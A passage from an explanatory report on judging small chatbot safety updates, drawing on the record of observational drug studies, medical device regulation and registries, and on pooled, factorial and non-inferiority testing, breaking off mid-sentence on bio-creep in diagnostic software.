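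Two of the failures resemble the running example. In a trial of a diabetes drug, cardiovascular events were as common with the drug as with a placebo, a ratio of 1.00. The database study found a ratio of 0.81, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.86, an apparently precise reduction of 19%. Insurance records contain no placebo, so the researchers used an older and much cheaper class of drugs instead, and they expected differences in wealth to distort the comparison. In the other failure, the database study closely emulated a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but it found a ratio of 0.83 where the trial had found 1.01.

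*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 106 emulations. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the trial results overall, and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Only 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's, so errors of at least 20%, as large as the whole effect in the running example, were quite common.

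### Facebook advertising

A chatbot company may hope to do better because it records far more about its users than an insurer does about its patients. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each, to test whether detailed records are enough. Each experiment had randomly assigned which users could see an advertisement. To imitate an advertiser with no control group, they ignored the users who had been assigned not to see it, and compared those who saw it with those who could have seen it but did not.

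They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics in two ways. One compared users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how users would respond. The table shows each method's median estimate of how much the advertisements increased each kind of response.

| Response | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
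|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In three quarters of the comparisons, the estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental one. Both methods usually came closer than an unadjusted comparison, and larger samples helped somewhat, but neither was reliable. Gordon and colleagues mainly blame missing data. Facebook uses an auction to decide which advertisement to show, and the auction relies on constantly changing information, much of which platforms do not store.

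Facebook aims advertisements at people likely to respond, so the bias is probably larger for its advertisements than for an update released to whole countries. But a chatbot company has a similar problem if an automated system sends risky conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI's does with some sensitive ones. Those conversations would go wrong more often with any model, so the safer model could look worse than the ordinary one. To remove this bias, the company would need all the information the system used to make each choice.

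### Average agreement does not protect a single estimate

Reviews that average over many medical studies are more reassuring. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 34 earlier reviews and is the latest review of this question that Cochrane lists. The effect ratios from randomized trials were on average 1.08 times those from observational studies, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.15. Toews and colleagues describe this as no difference or a very small one, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. But even this average difference matters when the effect is small. If an observational study found a ratio of 0.80, trials would find about 0.86 on average, a reduction of 14% instead of 20%.

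Individual studies can be much further off than the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If half of all studies overstate a ratio by 20% and the other half understate it by about as much, the average is close to correct even though every study is wrong. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews of drug research and found no significant difference on average between observational studies and randomized trials. Yet 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences the paper classed as extreme, and in 17.6% the two kinds of study differed significantly and found effects in opposite directions.

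RCT-DUPLICATE shows the same pattern. The average difference between the logarithms of the trial and database ratios was only 0.01, but 95% of the differences should lie between −0.38 and 0.39. For a database estimate of 0.8, this range corresponds to trial results from 0.55 to 1.18. Some of the spread is chance error in the trials and the database studies. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, without this error, a standard deviation of about 0.15 would remain, which includes both bias and real differences between the patients and treatments studied.

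### An interval that includes bias

These figures can serve as values of τ in the running example. With 35,000 responses per version, σ is about 0.08 on the log scale, where a 20% reduction is −0.223. The table shows the 95% interval for the risk ratio with and without allowance for bias, assuming an observed ratio of 0.8 and an average bias of zero.

| Responses per version | No bias term | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.15 |
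|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 0.68 to 0.94 | 0.62 to 1.03 | 0.57 to 1.12 |
| 350,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.59 to 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.07 |

Without a bias term, 35,000 responses per version are enough for a significant result. With the same data and a τ of 0.10, the interval includes 1, so the update may have had no effect or even increased the rate. Ten times as much data barely brings the upper limit below 1, and no amount of data does so with a τ of 0.15.

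Collecting more responses makes σ smaller but leaves τ unchanged, because the responses still come from the same two groups, with the same hidden difference between them. Even with unlimited responses, an observed reduction of 20% is significant only if τ is below about 0.11. For a reduction of 5%, the limit is about 0.026. A tenfold reduction would still be highly significant with a τ of 0.15.

The right value of τ for a chatbot may differ greatly from one estimated from drug studies. A company that compares similar countries over the same weeks might have a much smaller τ, while one that compares paying customers with free users could have a larger one. Past updates that reached users at random would be the best guide, because the company could compare their measured effects with what a non-randomized analysis would have found. Without such updates, it can use negative controls or report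 the result for several values of τ.

### Ways to reduce hidden bias

Defenders of observational evidence reply that many of its worst failures come from poor design. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* reanalysed 29 of the comparisons in RCT-DUPLICATE. According to Wang, Tang and colleagues' review, three design differences explained a substantial part of the disagreement between the trials and the database studies: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier medication at the start of the trial, and effects that take a long time to appear. Where these differences were present, the trial and the database study had measured partly different effects.

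Specifying a target trial can prevent serious mistakes. The review describes a Swedish study that emulated a trial of when to start dialysis. Like the trial, the study found that timing had almost no effect on mortality. Conventional analyses counted patients' time in ways that favoured those who had already survived, and they reached the opposite conclusion.

A chatbot developer can make the same mistake by defining updated users as those who have used the new version for at least a month. The comparison would then omit anyone who left after a dangerous answer in the first week. A target trial starts counting on the day each person becomes eligible for the update and keeps everyone eligible in the analysis, including those who leave. *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises reviewers to examine specific features of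 a study instead of relying on labels for its design.

Emulation does not remove hidden confounding, however, and its record may look better than it is. Researchers usually knew the trial's result before they tried to reproduce it, and only 17 of the 49 emulation studies in the review had publicly registered their plans. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials. But an older study cited in the review examined 16 comparisons in which the observational results came out before the trials, and found that the observational results markedly overstated the benefits for mortality.

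Several designs with different weaknesses can reduce hidden bias further if they agree. A developer could compare countries with and without the update using difference-in-differences, replay old conversations through both versions, and compare users just before and after the update. Local events can distort the first comparison, imperfect simulation the second, and seasonal changes the third. If the three had independent biases, each with a τ of 0.15, the bias in their average would have a standard deviation of 0.15 / √3, or about 0.09. With unlimited data and an average ratio of 0.8, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.95, which excludes 1, the ratio for no effect. But if all three designs use a grader biased toward the new version's style, their biases are not independent and agreement between them would be misleading.

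A dose-response pattern, in which a stronger intervention has a larger effect, also makes some hidden factors less plausible. Suppose the developer runs a filter at four strengths in different countries, and the rates of undesired responses are 1.0%, 0.93%, 0.87% and 0.8%, from the weakest setting to the strictest. A hidden factor could explain this only if it also varied with the filter's strength. That would be surprising if the developer had chosen the settings without regard to risk, but much less so if users had chosen their own. Cautious people might choose stricter filters and also ask less dangerous questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the filter did nothing.

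## How medical device assessment judges gradual improvement

Manufacturers of pacemakers and artificial hips keep making changes meant to improve existing products slightly. Very few of these changes get their own randomized trial, so device regulators have spent decades deciding what other evidence to accept for a small improvement.

### Why devices are harder to evaluate than drugs

A drug keeps the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, so a ten-year-old trial still applies to it. A device may have changed several times since its trial. Drummond, Tarricone and Torbica (2018), in *Economic Evaluation of Medical Devices*, add that a device's results depend on the person using it. Surgeons usually get better results as they gain experience with a device, an effect called the learning curve, so an early trial may understate what the device can do. (The three economists also worked on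 MedtecHTA, a European research project on how to assess devices.)

In German hospitals, deaths after a keyhole operation to repair a bulging artery fell between 2006 and 2013. Deaths after a related operation showed no similar trend, possibly because surgeons had already learned the necessary skills from the first operation. Drummond and colleagues also cite the objection that drugs differ from devices only in degree, since doctors learn to prescribe a drug more precisely over time.

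Left ventricular assist devices (LVADs), pumps that surgeons implant to support a failing heart, show how fast a device can change. *Technological advances and clinical application of left ventricular assist devices* describes three generations. The first, HeartMate XVE, pumped blood in pulses, like a heart, and was too bulky for small patients. HeartMate II was much smaller and pumped blood continuously, but its mechanical bearings could damage the blood and cause clots. In HeartMate 3, magnets hold the rotor in place without mechanical contact.

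In the main trial of HeartMate II, 58% of its patients were alive after two years, compared with 24% of those with the older XVE, according to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*. *Ventricular Assist Devices* reports that results also improved within the HeartMate II generation, with one-year survival rising steadily to 85%. We can't tell from the rise in survival alone whether surgeons became more skilled, the manufacturer improved the pump, or doctors began to choose healthier patients.

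A device trial takes two to three years at best, according to *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices*, and manufacturers worry that the device will be out of date by the time the results arrive. The article recommends planning for changes during the trial and classifying each one as substantial or not. It also points out that an older device becomes outdated only once someone has shown that a newer one is better.

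### What regulators compare a modified device with

American and European regulators offer three main ways to get a modified device approved without repeating the original research. All three rely on evidence about an earlier device but differ in which device that can be and how similar it must be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all moderate-risk devices through **substantial equivalence**, also known as the 510(k) route. The manufacturer compares the new device with one already on the market, which may be a competitor's, and argues that the two are similar enough for the existing clinical data to cover both. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer has to file a new application if it later changes the device significantly. A successful application shows that the new device is acceptable because the old one was, but it doesn't show that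 the new one is better.

**Supplements to an existing approval.** High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and LVADs, need a full approval based on clinical data. Even these data often come from studies without random assignment. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that only 36% of the main trials behind new high-risk heart devices between 2005 and 2020 were randomized. After approval, the manufacturer compares each modified version with its own approved device and files a supplement. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted 10,776 supplements for 373 devices:

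| Type of supplement | Typical change | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New medical uses, some major design changes | 1.2% |
| 180-day | Major design changes, labelling | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% |
| Special | Labelling that improves safety | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing | 67.3% |

Only panel-track supplements require clinical data. For the others, the FDA can accept a change without any new evidence from patients.

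*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices. Between 1979 and 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Manufacturers kept modifying a device for a median of 15 years, and 37% of the supplements changed its design. Rome and colleagues also looked at 64 of the 180-day supplements approved between 2010 and 2012, a type that often involves significant design changes. Only 15 (23%) included new clinical data.

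**European equivalence.** In the European Union, private certification companies called notified bodies assess devices. A manufacturer may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but a regulation that took effect in 2021 made this harder by requiring the two devices to match on technical, biological and clinical criteria. *Advancing Regulatory Oversight of Medical Device Trials* reports that manufacturers have trouble meeting these criteria because competitors keep the necessary data secret, and that more manufacturers now run their own clinical studies as a result. A manufacturer that modifies its own device must meet the same conditions or carry out a new clinical investigation.

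The stricter rules still leave gaps. In *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025) point out that the regulation requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but doesn't define how much is sufficient. In their view, a high-risk device could still reach European patients without any pre-release clinical investigation. They also warn of "camouflage", in which a new variant of a hip or knee implant performs worse than earlier versions but carries the same brand name. Anyone who looks up the brand's record then finds the results of a different implant.

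### Whether modifications cause harm

Dubin and colleagues tested whether devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled. For each additional supplement per year, the risk of a recall was 28% higher, and the risk of the most serious type was 32% higher. But the researchers acknowledge that popular devices may attract both more modifications and more reports of defects. A manufacturer that discovers a defect may also file supplements to fix it, so the defect could cause both the supplements and the recall.

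Dubin and colleagues cite another comparison that is even easier to misread. Devices with full approval are three times as likely to be recalled as those cleared through substantial equivalence, although they face stricter requirements. The FDA demands more clinical data for implants that can kill a patient when they fail, so the higher recall rate doesn't mean that the data make devices dangerous.

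Individual cases show more clearly how a small change can go wrong. In 2010 the FDA approved a 180-day supplement for HeartMate II that changed the part protecting the blood tube from bending near the pump. In 2012 it issued its most serious class of recall because this kind of part was coming loose. Dubin and colleagues connect the two events, although the FDA's database does not. Sprint Fidelis and Riata, two brands of wire that connect defibrillators to the heart, also came to market through supplements. Surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls in 2007 and 2011, and investigators linked the wires to several deaths.

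### Fixed performance targets

If a randomized trial isn't feasible, researchers can compare a new device with an objective performance criterion instead of a control group. This is a numerical target drawn from earlier results with similar devices, such as a maximum share of heart valves that leak within a year. The device passes if its rate is convincingly better than the target.

Testing against a fixed target takes far fewer patients than a trial because nobody receives the old device and the analysis treats the target as exactly known. In the running example, suppose the developer sets a target of 1.0% from past data. If the new version's true rate is 0.8%, about 18,000 responses would give an 80% chance of showing that it is below the target, compared with 70,000 split between two groups. But like any before-and-after comparison, the test can mislead if the old version's rate has changed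 since the developer set the target.

In its guidance, the FDA ranks single-group studies with performance targets last among the designs it lists, but it regularly accepts them. According to *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, the FDA approved 52 devices between 2019 and 2023 on the basis of performance targets or historical controls (patients treated in the past). Three quarters of these were implants, and 40% sustained or supported life.

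For coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the heart's arteries, European advisers proposed using performance criteria only at an early stage, to decide whether a device should go on to a randomized trial. Unreliable criteria do less harm at that stage because the trial can correct the resulting errors.

### Registries

A registry records every patient who receives a certain type of device and what happens to them. Researchers can use it to compare devices that hospitals are using at the same time, and to keep checking for problems too rare to appear in a trial.

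Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, used an American registry to monitor Mynx, a device that seals the hole doctors make in the groin artery to treat the heart. They compared 73,124 patients who received Mynx with similar patients who received other closure devices. Complications such as bleeding occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx group and 0.8% of the comparison group. Monitoring produced the first alerts within 12 months, and an independent sample of 48,992 patients confirmed them.

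Majithia and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, examined how much sooner monitoring the registry could have detected the problem. They added records going back to July 2009 and simulated a check every three months, correcting for the repeated checks. They paired each Mynx patient with a patient who got another device but had been about equally likely to receive Mynx, based on 15 characteristics. Over the whole period, the complication rate was 1.20% with Mynx and 0.73% with other devices, a ratio of 1.63 (95% interval 1.50 to 1.79).

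The alert appeared after 15 months, in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. During that year, 24,949 more patients in the registry received the device. At the measured difference of 0.47 percentage points, about 117 of them had a complication they would have avoided with another device. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert could have avoided far more complications, 952 to 1,035. Their estimate covers a longer period, but it also appears to include complications that would have occurred with any device. Even among all 109,857 Mynx patients in the study, the excess over other devices was only about 520 complications.

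The study also found a difference about as small as the one in the running example. Of the Mynx patients, 1.73% needed a blood transfusion, compared with 1.45% of the others, a ratio of 1.19. Detecting this difference took 21 months. Hidden bias is a bigger problem for this result than for the main one, because the registry did not record some relevant facts, such as exactly where the doctor punctured the artery. If we allow for hidden bias with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale, one of the values used earlier for drug studies, the interval for transfusions becomes 0.97 to 1.46, which includes 1, or no effect. The interval for complications becomes 1.3 to 2.0, which still points to a real harm.

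Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The Australian joint replacement registry first published concerns about the ASR hip implant in 2006. In 2007 it reported that patients with the resurfacing version needed repeat operations more than twice as often as those with other implants of that type. The manufacturer, DePuy, did not withdraw the ASR in Australia until the end of 2009, when more than 5,500 Australians had received one. It recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010.

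The worldwide recall followed new British data. According to a report by the Parliament of Australia, these data showed that 12% to 13% of patients needed a repeat operation within five years, while the Australian registry's figure was 7.8%. Both figures may have been accurate for the patients and surgeons they covered, but a gap that large would easily hide a 20% difference between two versions of a hip implant.

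### IDEAL and CORE-MD

The IDEAL framework, which surgeons and researchers first developed for new operations, matches the type of study to the maturity of the technique. Its five stages are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. In the first two, a few surgeons try the technique and refine it. A trial during Development would test a version that they were about to change. Exploration involves more surgeons and patients, and shows how long surgeons take to learn the technique. In the Assessment stage, researchers compare it with the alternatives, preferably in a randomized trial. They then follow patients for years in the Long-term study stage.

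Tarricone, Ciani and colleagues (2020), in *Lifecycle evidence requirements for high-risk implantable medical devices*, noted that the device version of IDEAL was not yet in wide use. They also criticized frameworks in which evidence is supposed to arrive in a fixed order, because devices often enter routine use with little evidence and most of the evidence comes from that use.

Fraser and colleagues' recommendations come from CORE-MD, a project that the European Commission funded to advise regulators on study design. They reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices and found that only 19% of the studies of heart devices, 9% of those of orthopaedic implants and 29% of those of diabetes devices were randomized. CORE-MD proposes four stages, which correspond closely to IDEAL's:

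| Stage | Main question | Recommended studies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Is the device feasible, and does it cause early harm? | Reports on the first patients, small observational studies |
| Early | Does it work as intended, and how long do users take to learn it? | Single-group studies, performance criteria, matched comparisons |
| Confirmatory | Do patients do better than with the best alternative? | Randomized trials, or large observational studies if necessary |
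| Long-term | Does it remain safe and effective? | Registries, including trials run inside them |

A new device would normally need confirmatory evidence before approval if patients already have other options. For a serious condition without an effective treatment, CORE-MD would accept early evidence, on condition that the manufacturer completes further studies. The group also wants researchers to register every study in advance and publish its planned analysis.

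Many new devices are meant to improve on old ones in only some respects. A new hip, for example, might be easier to implant and only need to last as long as the old one. In such cases, CORE-MD accepts a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new device is worse by more than a set margin. Fraser and colleagues cite a recommended margin of 15% in relative terms, so the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the new device's failure rate to the old one's must be below 1.15. They warn against margins in percentage points. In a review of drug trials, the typical margin was nine points, which would allow complications to rise from 10% to almost 19%.

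If the new version is better, a non-inferiority test can require fewer incidents than a test for improvement. In the running example, the developer would need about 134 incidents under the old version to show that the new one is not more than 15% worse, compared with 354 to show that it is better. But if the two versions were equally safe, the non-inferiority test would require about 800 incidents per version. Passing it would not show that the new version is better, and several versions in a row could pass even if each was slightly worse than the one before.

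### Whether a small gain is worth its cost

Regulators decide whether a manufacturer may sell a device, while health technology assessment bodies advise health systems on whether to pay for it. These bodies therefore ask how much better the device is than current care and how much the improvement costs. Tarricone and colleagues note that regulators may have accepted evidence that does not show this, such as a comparison with the wrong alternative.

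Suppose an improved implant costs £100 more than the old one and lowers the share of patients who need a repeat operation from 1.0% to 0.8%. The health system would avoid one repeat operation for every 500 new implants it buys, at an extra cost of £50,000. A regulator could reasonably approve the implant even if an assessment body reasonably advised against paying the extra £100.

Assessment bodies often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Drummond and colleagues describe a British assessment of drug-coated stents that used a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. In 2004 the stents met this threshold for high-risk patients. By 2008 ordinary stents had become so much cheaper that the drug-coated ones no longer met it, although they worked as well as before.

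The learning curve can also change an assessment's conclusion. In a trial of two treatments for chest pain, the estimated cost of the newer one fell from £230,000 per QALY in 2000–01 to £18,000 in 2002–03 as its results improved. Assessors judging it after the first year would have rejected it, although it met the cost-effectiveness threshold two years later.

Cost-effectiveness studies of LVADs have also lagged behind the devices. Girling, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling payback from research into the efficacy of left-ventricular assist devices*, described early results as discouraging, but these concerned first-generation pumps. *Cost-Effectiveness of Left Ventricular Assist Devices as Destination Therapy* points out that later European studies, which still put the cost above €80,000 per QALY, used data from pumps that doctors had stopped implanting. The comparison treatment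 has also changed. The original HeartMate was tested against drug treatment, while the main trials of HeartMate II and HeartMate 3 compared each pump with its predecessor. A recent British assessment found no completed study that compared HeartMate 3 directly with drug treatment, the comparison a health system needs if the alternative is no pump.

Most assessment bodies give little guidance on such questions. In *Critical Review of European Health-Economic Guidelines for the Health Technology Assessment*, Blüher, Saunders and colleagues (2019), who work for a consultancy, found that only four of 22 national guidelines treated devices separately from drugs. The Dutch guideline went furthest, suggesting that because devices improve in small steps, assessors should look only a short time ahead and count intermediate benefits, such as a shorter procedure, that may not show up in patients' quality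 of life.

When the evidence is promising but limited, a health system can pay for a device on condition that someone collects the missing data. Drummond and colleagues recommend performance-based risk-sharing, in which payment depends on the results. For the implant above, the health system might pay the extra £100 for two years and get it back if more than 0.9% of patients need a repeat operation. That limit is halfway between the old rate and the promised one.

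Such an agreement still needs enough patients. With 10,000 patients, an implant with no benefit would stay below the limit by chance about 16% of the time, and one with the full benefit would exceed it about 13% of the time. The agreement also assumes that the old implant would still have a rate of 1.0%, so it has the same weakness as a fixed performance target.

### The case for lighter evidence and the case against

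The main argument for lighter evidence requirements is that waiting also harms patients. A person with heart failure who had to wait several years for HeartMate II could easily have died in the meantime. Drummond and colleagues add that trials are expensive for small companies, whose products often bring prices down. Stricter rules could also force manufacturers to repeat studies unnecessarily.

Trials of older versions of a device can give a cautious estimate of the current version's benefits. When British researchers assessed a staple gun for haemorrhoid surgery, most trials had used earlier versions. If the later changes were improvements and surgeons could switch to the new version easily, those trials would understate the current gun's benefits.

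That reasoning assumes the changes are improvements, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish. The manufacturers of the two defibrillator wires presumably also thought they were improving their products. Fraser and colleagues argue that trials are ethically justified when patients already have a good alternative, because a new device might be worse than that alternative.

When regulators approve a device early and leave studies for afterwards, as supporters of lighter evidence often propose, manufacturers have little reason to finish the studies once they can sell the device. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites findings that manufacturers had completed and published only about one in three of the studies the FDA required after approval, even eight to ten years later. European certification companies can attach conditions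 to their certificates but rarely do so, according to Fraser and colleagues. Patients may also refuse to join a later randomized trial, since they can get the new device without it.

Early approval makes most sense when patients have no good alternative and the approval expires unless the manufacturer produces the required data. It is harder to justify for a small change to a device that already works, because patients lose little by waiting and a faulty device may stay in their bodies for years.

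### What carries over to AI systems

Direct comparisons between device assessment and AI mostly concern medical software. CORE-MD published separate recommendations for AI-enabled devices instead of applying its general ones. *A roadmap for safe, regulation-compliant Living Labs*, a proposal for testing digital health tools in realistic settings, suggests that researchers could seek permission to study a range of versions instead of one fixed version. They would have to define and justify the limits of that range in advance. Developers could then improve a tool during a study without restarting the study. Regulators have also begun to apply this approach to software already on sale.

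General-purpose chatbots change at least as often as medical devices, but a chatbot trial is much less likely to be out of date by the time it ends. A device trial takes years mainly because patients need time to recover or get worse. A grader can judge a chatbot's response at once, and a large service produces enough responses for a trial in minutes. Rare, serious harm is an exception, because collecting enough reports of it can take as long as a device trial.

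Users of AI systems also have a learning curve, as the image generator experiment by Jahani and colleagues showed. Practice usually makes a surgeon's use of a device safer, but some chatbot users learn to get around a filter. A safety update may look most effective in its first week, so the developer should measure its effect again later.

Arguments from similarity are weaker for AI than for devices. Engineers can often predict how a slightly thicker wire will behave, but retraining a model on a few thousand examples can change its answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. But developers can test both versions on the same questions, so they should base a claim of equivalence on a comparison of behaviour, with a non-inferiority margin, and not on how little they changed the model.

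Chatbot logs resemble a registry with nearly complete enrolment, but they rarely record what happened to the user afterwards. They also lack a comparison group when a company moves all its users to a new model at once. Researchers could detect the problem with Mynx because hospitals were using other closure devices at the same time.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse in software. Removing a faulty hip implant takes another operation, while a developer can restore the previous model within hours. That is a good reason to require less evidence for a chatbot update than for an implant, provided the developer has a way to notice the mistake. However, an update can reach every user on the same day, whereas surgeons implant a new device one patient at a time, which limits the harm while a registry collects data.

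## How small changes add up

Many safety updates have smaller effects than the one in the running example. Suppose a developer releases ten in a year, and each cuts the rate of undesired responses by 3%. The first lowers the rate from 1.0% to 0.97%, and each later update cuts the remaining rate by another 3%. After all ten, the rate is 1.0% × 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74%, about 26% lower than at the start.

If each version is tested on separate inputs, the usual sample-size formula shows that detecting the first update's effect with 80% power requires about 1.7 million inputs per version. Comparing the original with the tenth version, which tests all ten updates together, takes about 19,600 inputs per version. This is because the combined difference is almost nine times as large, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the difference. Testing the ten updates one after another would take about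 39 million responses, a thousand times as many as the pooled test.

Pooling also helps with errors that more data can't reduce. In the earlier example of training noise, the difference between two models varied by 0.14 percentage points because of their random seeds alone. That is nearly five times the gain from one 3% update, but only about half the gain from all ten. A larger effect is also harder to explain by hidden bias, provided the developer compares the two versions under the same conditions, for example by replaying the same recent conversations through both. Comparing last year's logs with this year's would add the effects of a year of changes in users and their requests to the measured difference.

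The developer has to decide whether to release each update long before the pooled result is available, so it has to accept updates on weaker grounds, such as a good reason to expect a benefit and a check for obvious damage. The pooled test later shows whether those decisions were right on the whole.

### Finding out which update worked

A pooled test can't show which updates helped. One update that cut failures by 26% and nine that did nothing would give the same result as ten cuts of 3%. Eight cuts of 5% and two increases of 5% would give almost the same result, a total reduction of 27%. A pooled test is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the service is safer than a year ago. But the developer also needs to know which updates helped if some have drawbacks, such as a filter that slows down every response, or if it wants to use the successful ones in the next model.

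A factorial design recovers some of this information by testing updates in combination. For a filter and a reworded instruction, the developer would run four versions:

| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| Filter | 0.90% | 0.81% |

Each response is used in two comparisons, because comparing the rows shows the filter's effect and comparing the columns shows the instruction's. Ten updates have 1,024 possible combinations, but the developer doesn't need a large sample of each. A program can switch each update on or off at random for every input. For each update, the developer then compares the half of the inputs that had it with the half that didn't. About 3.9 million responses would give 80% power for each of the ten updates, before any correction for making ten comparisons. That is still a very large test, but separate tests would need ten times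 as many responses in total.

The design can also reveal an interaction, where one update's effect depends on whether another is present. If the filter and the instruction mostly prevent the same failures, the rate with both might be 0.88% instead of 0.81%. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many responses as detecting a single update's effect of the same size.

Retraining is harder to switch on and off because each update usually starts from the model the previous one produced, so the developer would have to train a separate model for every combination. Removing one component at a time from the final system (ablation) requires only ten extra versions. With 19,600 inputs for each of these and for the full system, or about 216,000 responses, the developer could identify a component that was responsible for the whole gain, but not one that contributed 3%. Ablation can also underestimate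 components that overlap. If two filters block the same failures, removing either one changes nothing, and a developer who then removed both as useless would lose the protection they provide.

A developer who has kept every version can test whether the gains came early or late in the year, without training anything. Comparing the original with the fifth version would take about 72,000 inputs per version, and comparing the fifth with the tenth would take about 84,000.

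### Small losses and the non-inferiority margin

Losses compound just as gains do. If each of the ten updates also made the model refuse 5% more harmless requests, by the end of the year it would give 26% fewer undesired responses but refuse 63% more harmless requests.

Developers often accept a change that isn't meant to improve a particular measure, as long as it passes a non-inferiority test on that measure. The test's margin is the largest loss they will accept. If the margin is 5%, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one must lie below 1.05. Developers should set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough for the change to pass.

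Finding no significant difference is a much weaker standard than passing a non-inferiority test. With 2,100 separate inputs per version, a new version 20% worse than the old one would show no significant difference about nine times out of ten. It would fail a non-inferiority test almost every time, because such a small sample gives a very wide interval. Even if two versions are equally safe, showing this to within 5% with a non-inferiority test takes about 6,600 incidents per version, or 660,000 inputs at a failure rate of 1%.

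Even a large, careful test allows some loss, and the allowed loss compounds if the developer always compares a new version with the previous one. With a margin of *M*, the rate after *k* updates can be up to (1 + *M*)<sup>*k*</sup> times the original. The table starts from a rate of 1.0%.

| Updates | Each 3% better | Each 2% worse | Each 5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97% | 1.02% | 1.05% |
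| 5 | 0.86% | 1.10% | 1.28% |
| 10 | 0.74% | 1.22% | 1.63% |
| 20 | 0.54% | 1.49% | 2.65% |

The last column shows the worst case that a 5% margin permits. This case is unlikely to occur over a series of tests, because a version that is truly 5% worse has only about a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger. A version that is 2% worse would pass a test with 660,000 inputs per version about 38% of the time, and would pass a larger test more often. Ten such versions would raise the rate by 22% and almost cancel the gain in the running example, even though each had passed a proper test.

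The developer can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the original model. If no version may be more than 5% worse than the original, the tenth can't be 63% worse. This test also takes few inputs when the updates work. If a version's true rate is 26% below the original's, only about 15,000 inputs are needed to show that it isn't 5% worse.

A reference that never changes can also let a worse version through. Once the rate has fallen to 0.74%, a new version with a rate of 1.0% could still pass against the original, despite being 36% worse than its predecessor. The developer should therefore update the reference, but only to a version that has proved better than the current reference.

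### Metal-on-metal hips

Clearing medical devices by substantial equivalence can produce long chains of comparisons, because the earlier device may have been cleared the same way. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestors of DePuy's ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. They went back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 socket components.

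The clearance focused on three features of the ASR XL: a porous surface for bone to grow into, the metal-on-metal joint, and balls larger than those of the earlier total hips it was compared with. The combination was new, but the evaluation only compared selected features with those of earlier devices. This can miss interactions, for example if large balls are safe with one socket material and harmful with another. Ardaugh and colleagues also point out that many of the earlier devices in such chains had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and some were no longer used because of poor results.

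The Australian and British figures described earlier revealed the ASR's high rate of repeat operations, but they don't show how the problem arose. The implants could have got worse gradually. If each device failed 5% more often than the one before it, the failure rate would double in about 14 steps. Alternatively, the ASR's new combination of features could have caused the whole problem. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart without outcome data for each ancestor.

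On 6 May 2011, after the ASR recall, the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In a 2013 interview with UCSF, Redberg called for randomized trials of high-risk devices before approval.

### Simulations of bio-creep

Drug researchers call a gradual decline through successive non-inferiority trials "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether it could also happen to diagnostic software. They simulated applying a set of automatic approval rules to new versions that a manufacturer keeps proposing. The software sorts patients into those with and without a disease. A new version is acceptable if its sensitivity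 and specificity are each no more than five percentage points below the reference version's and at least one is higher.

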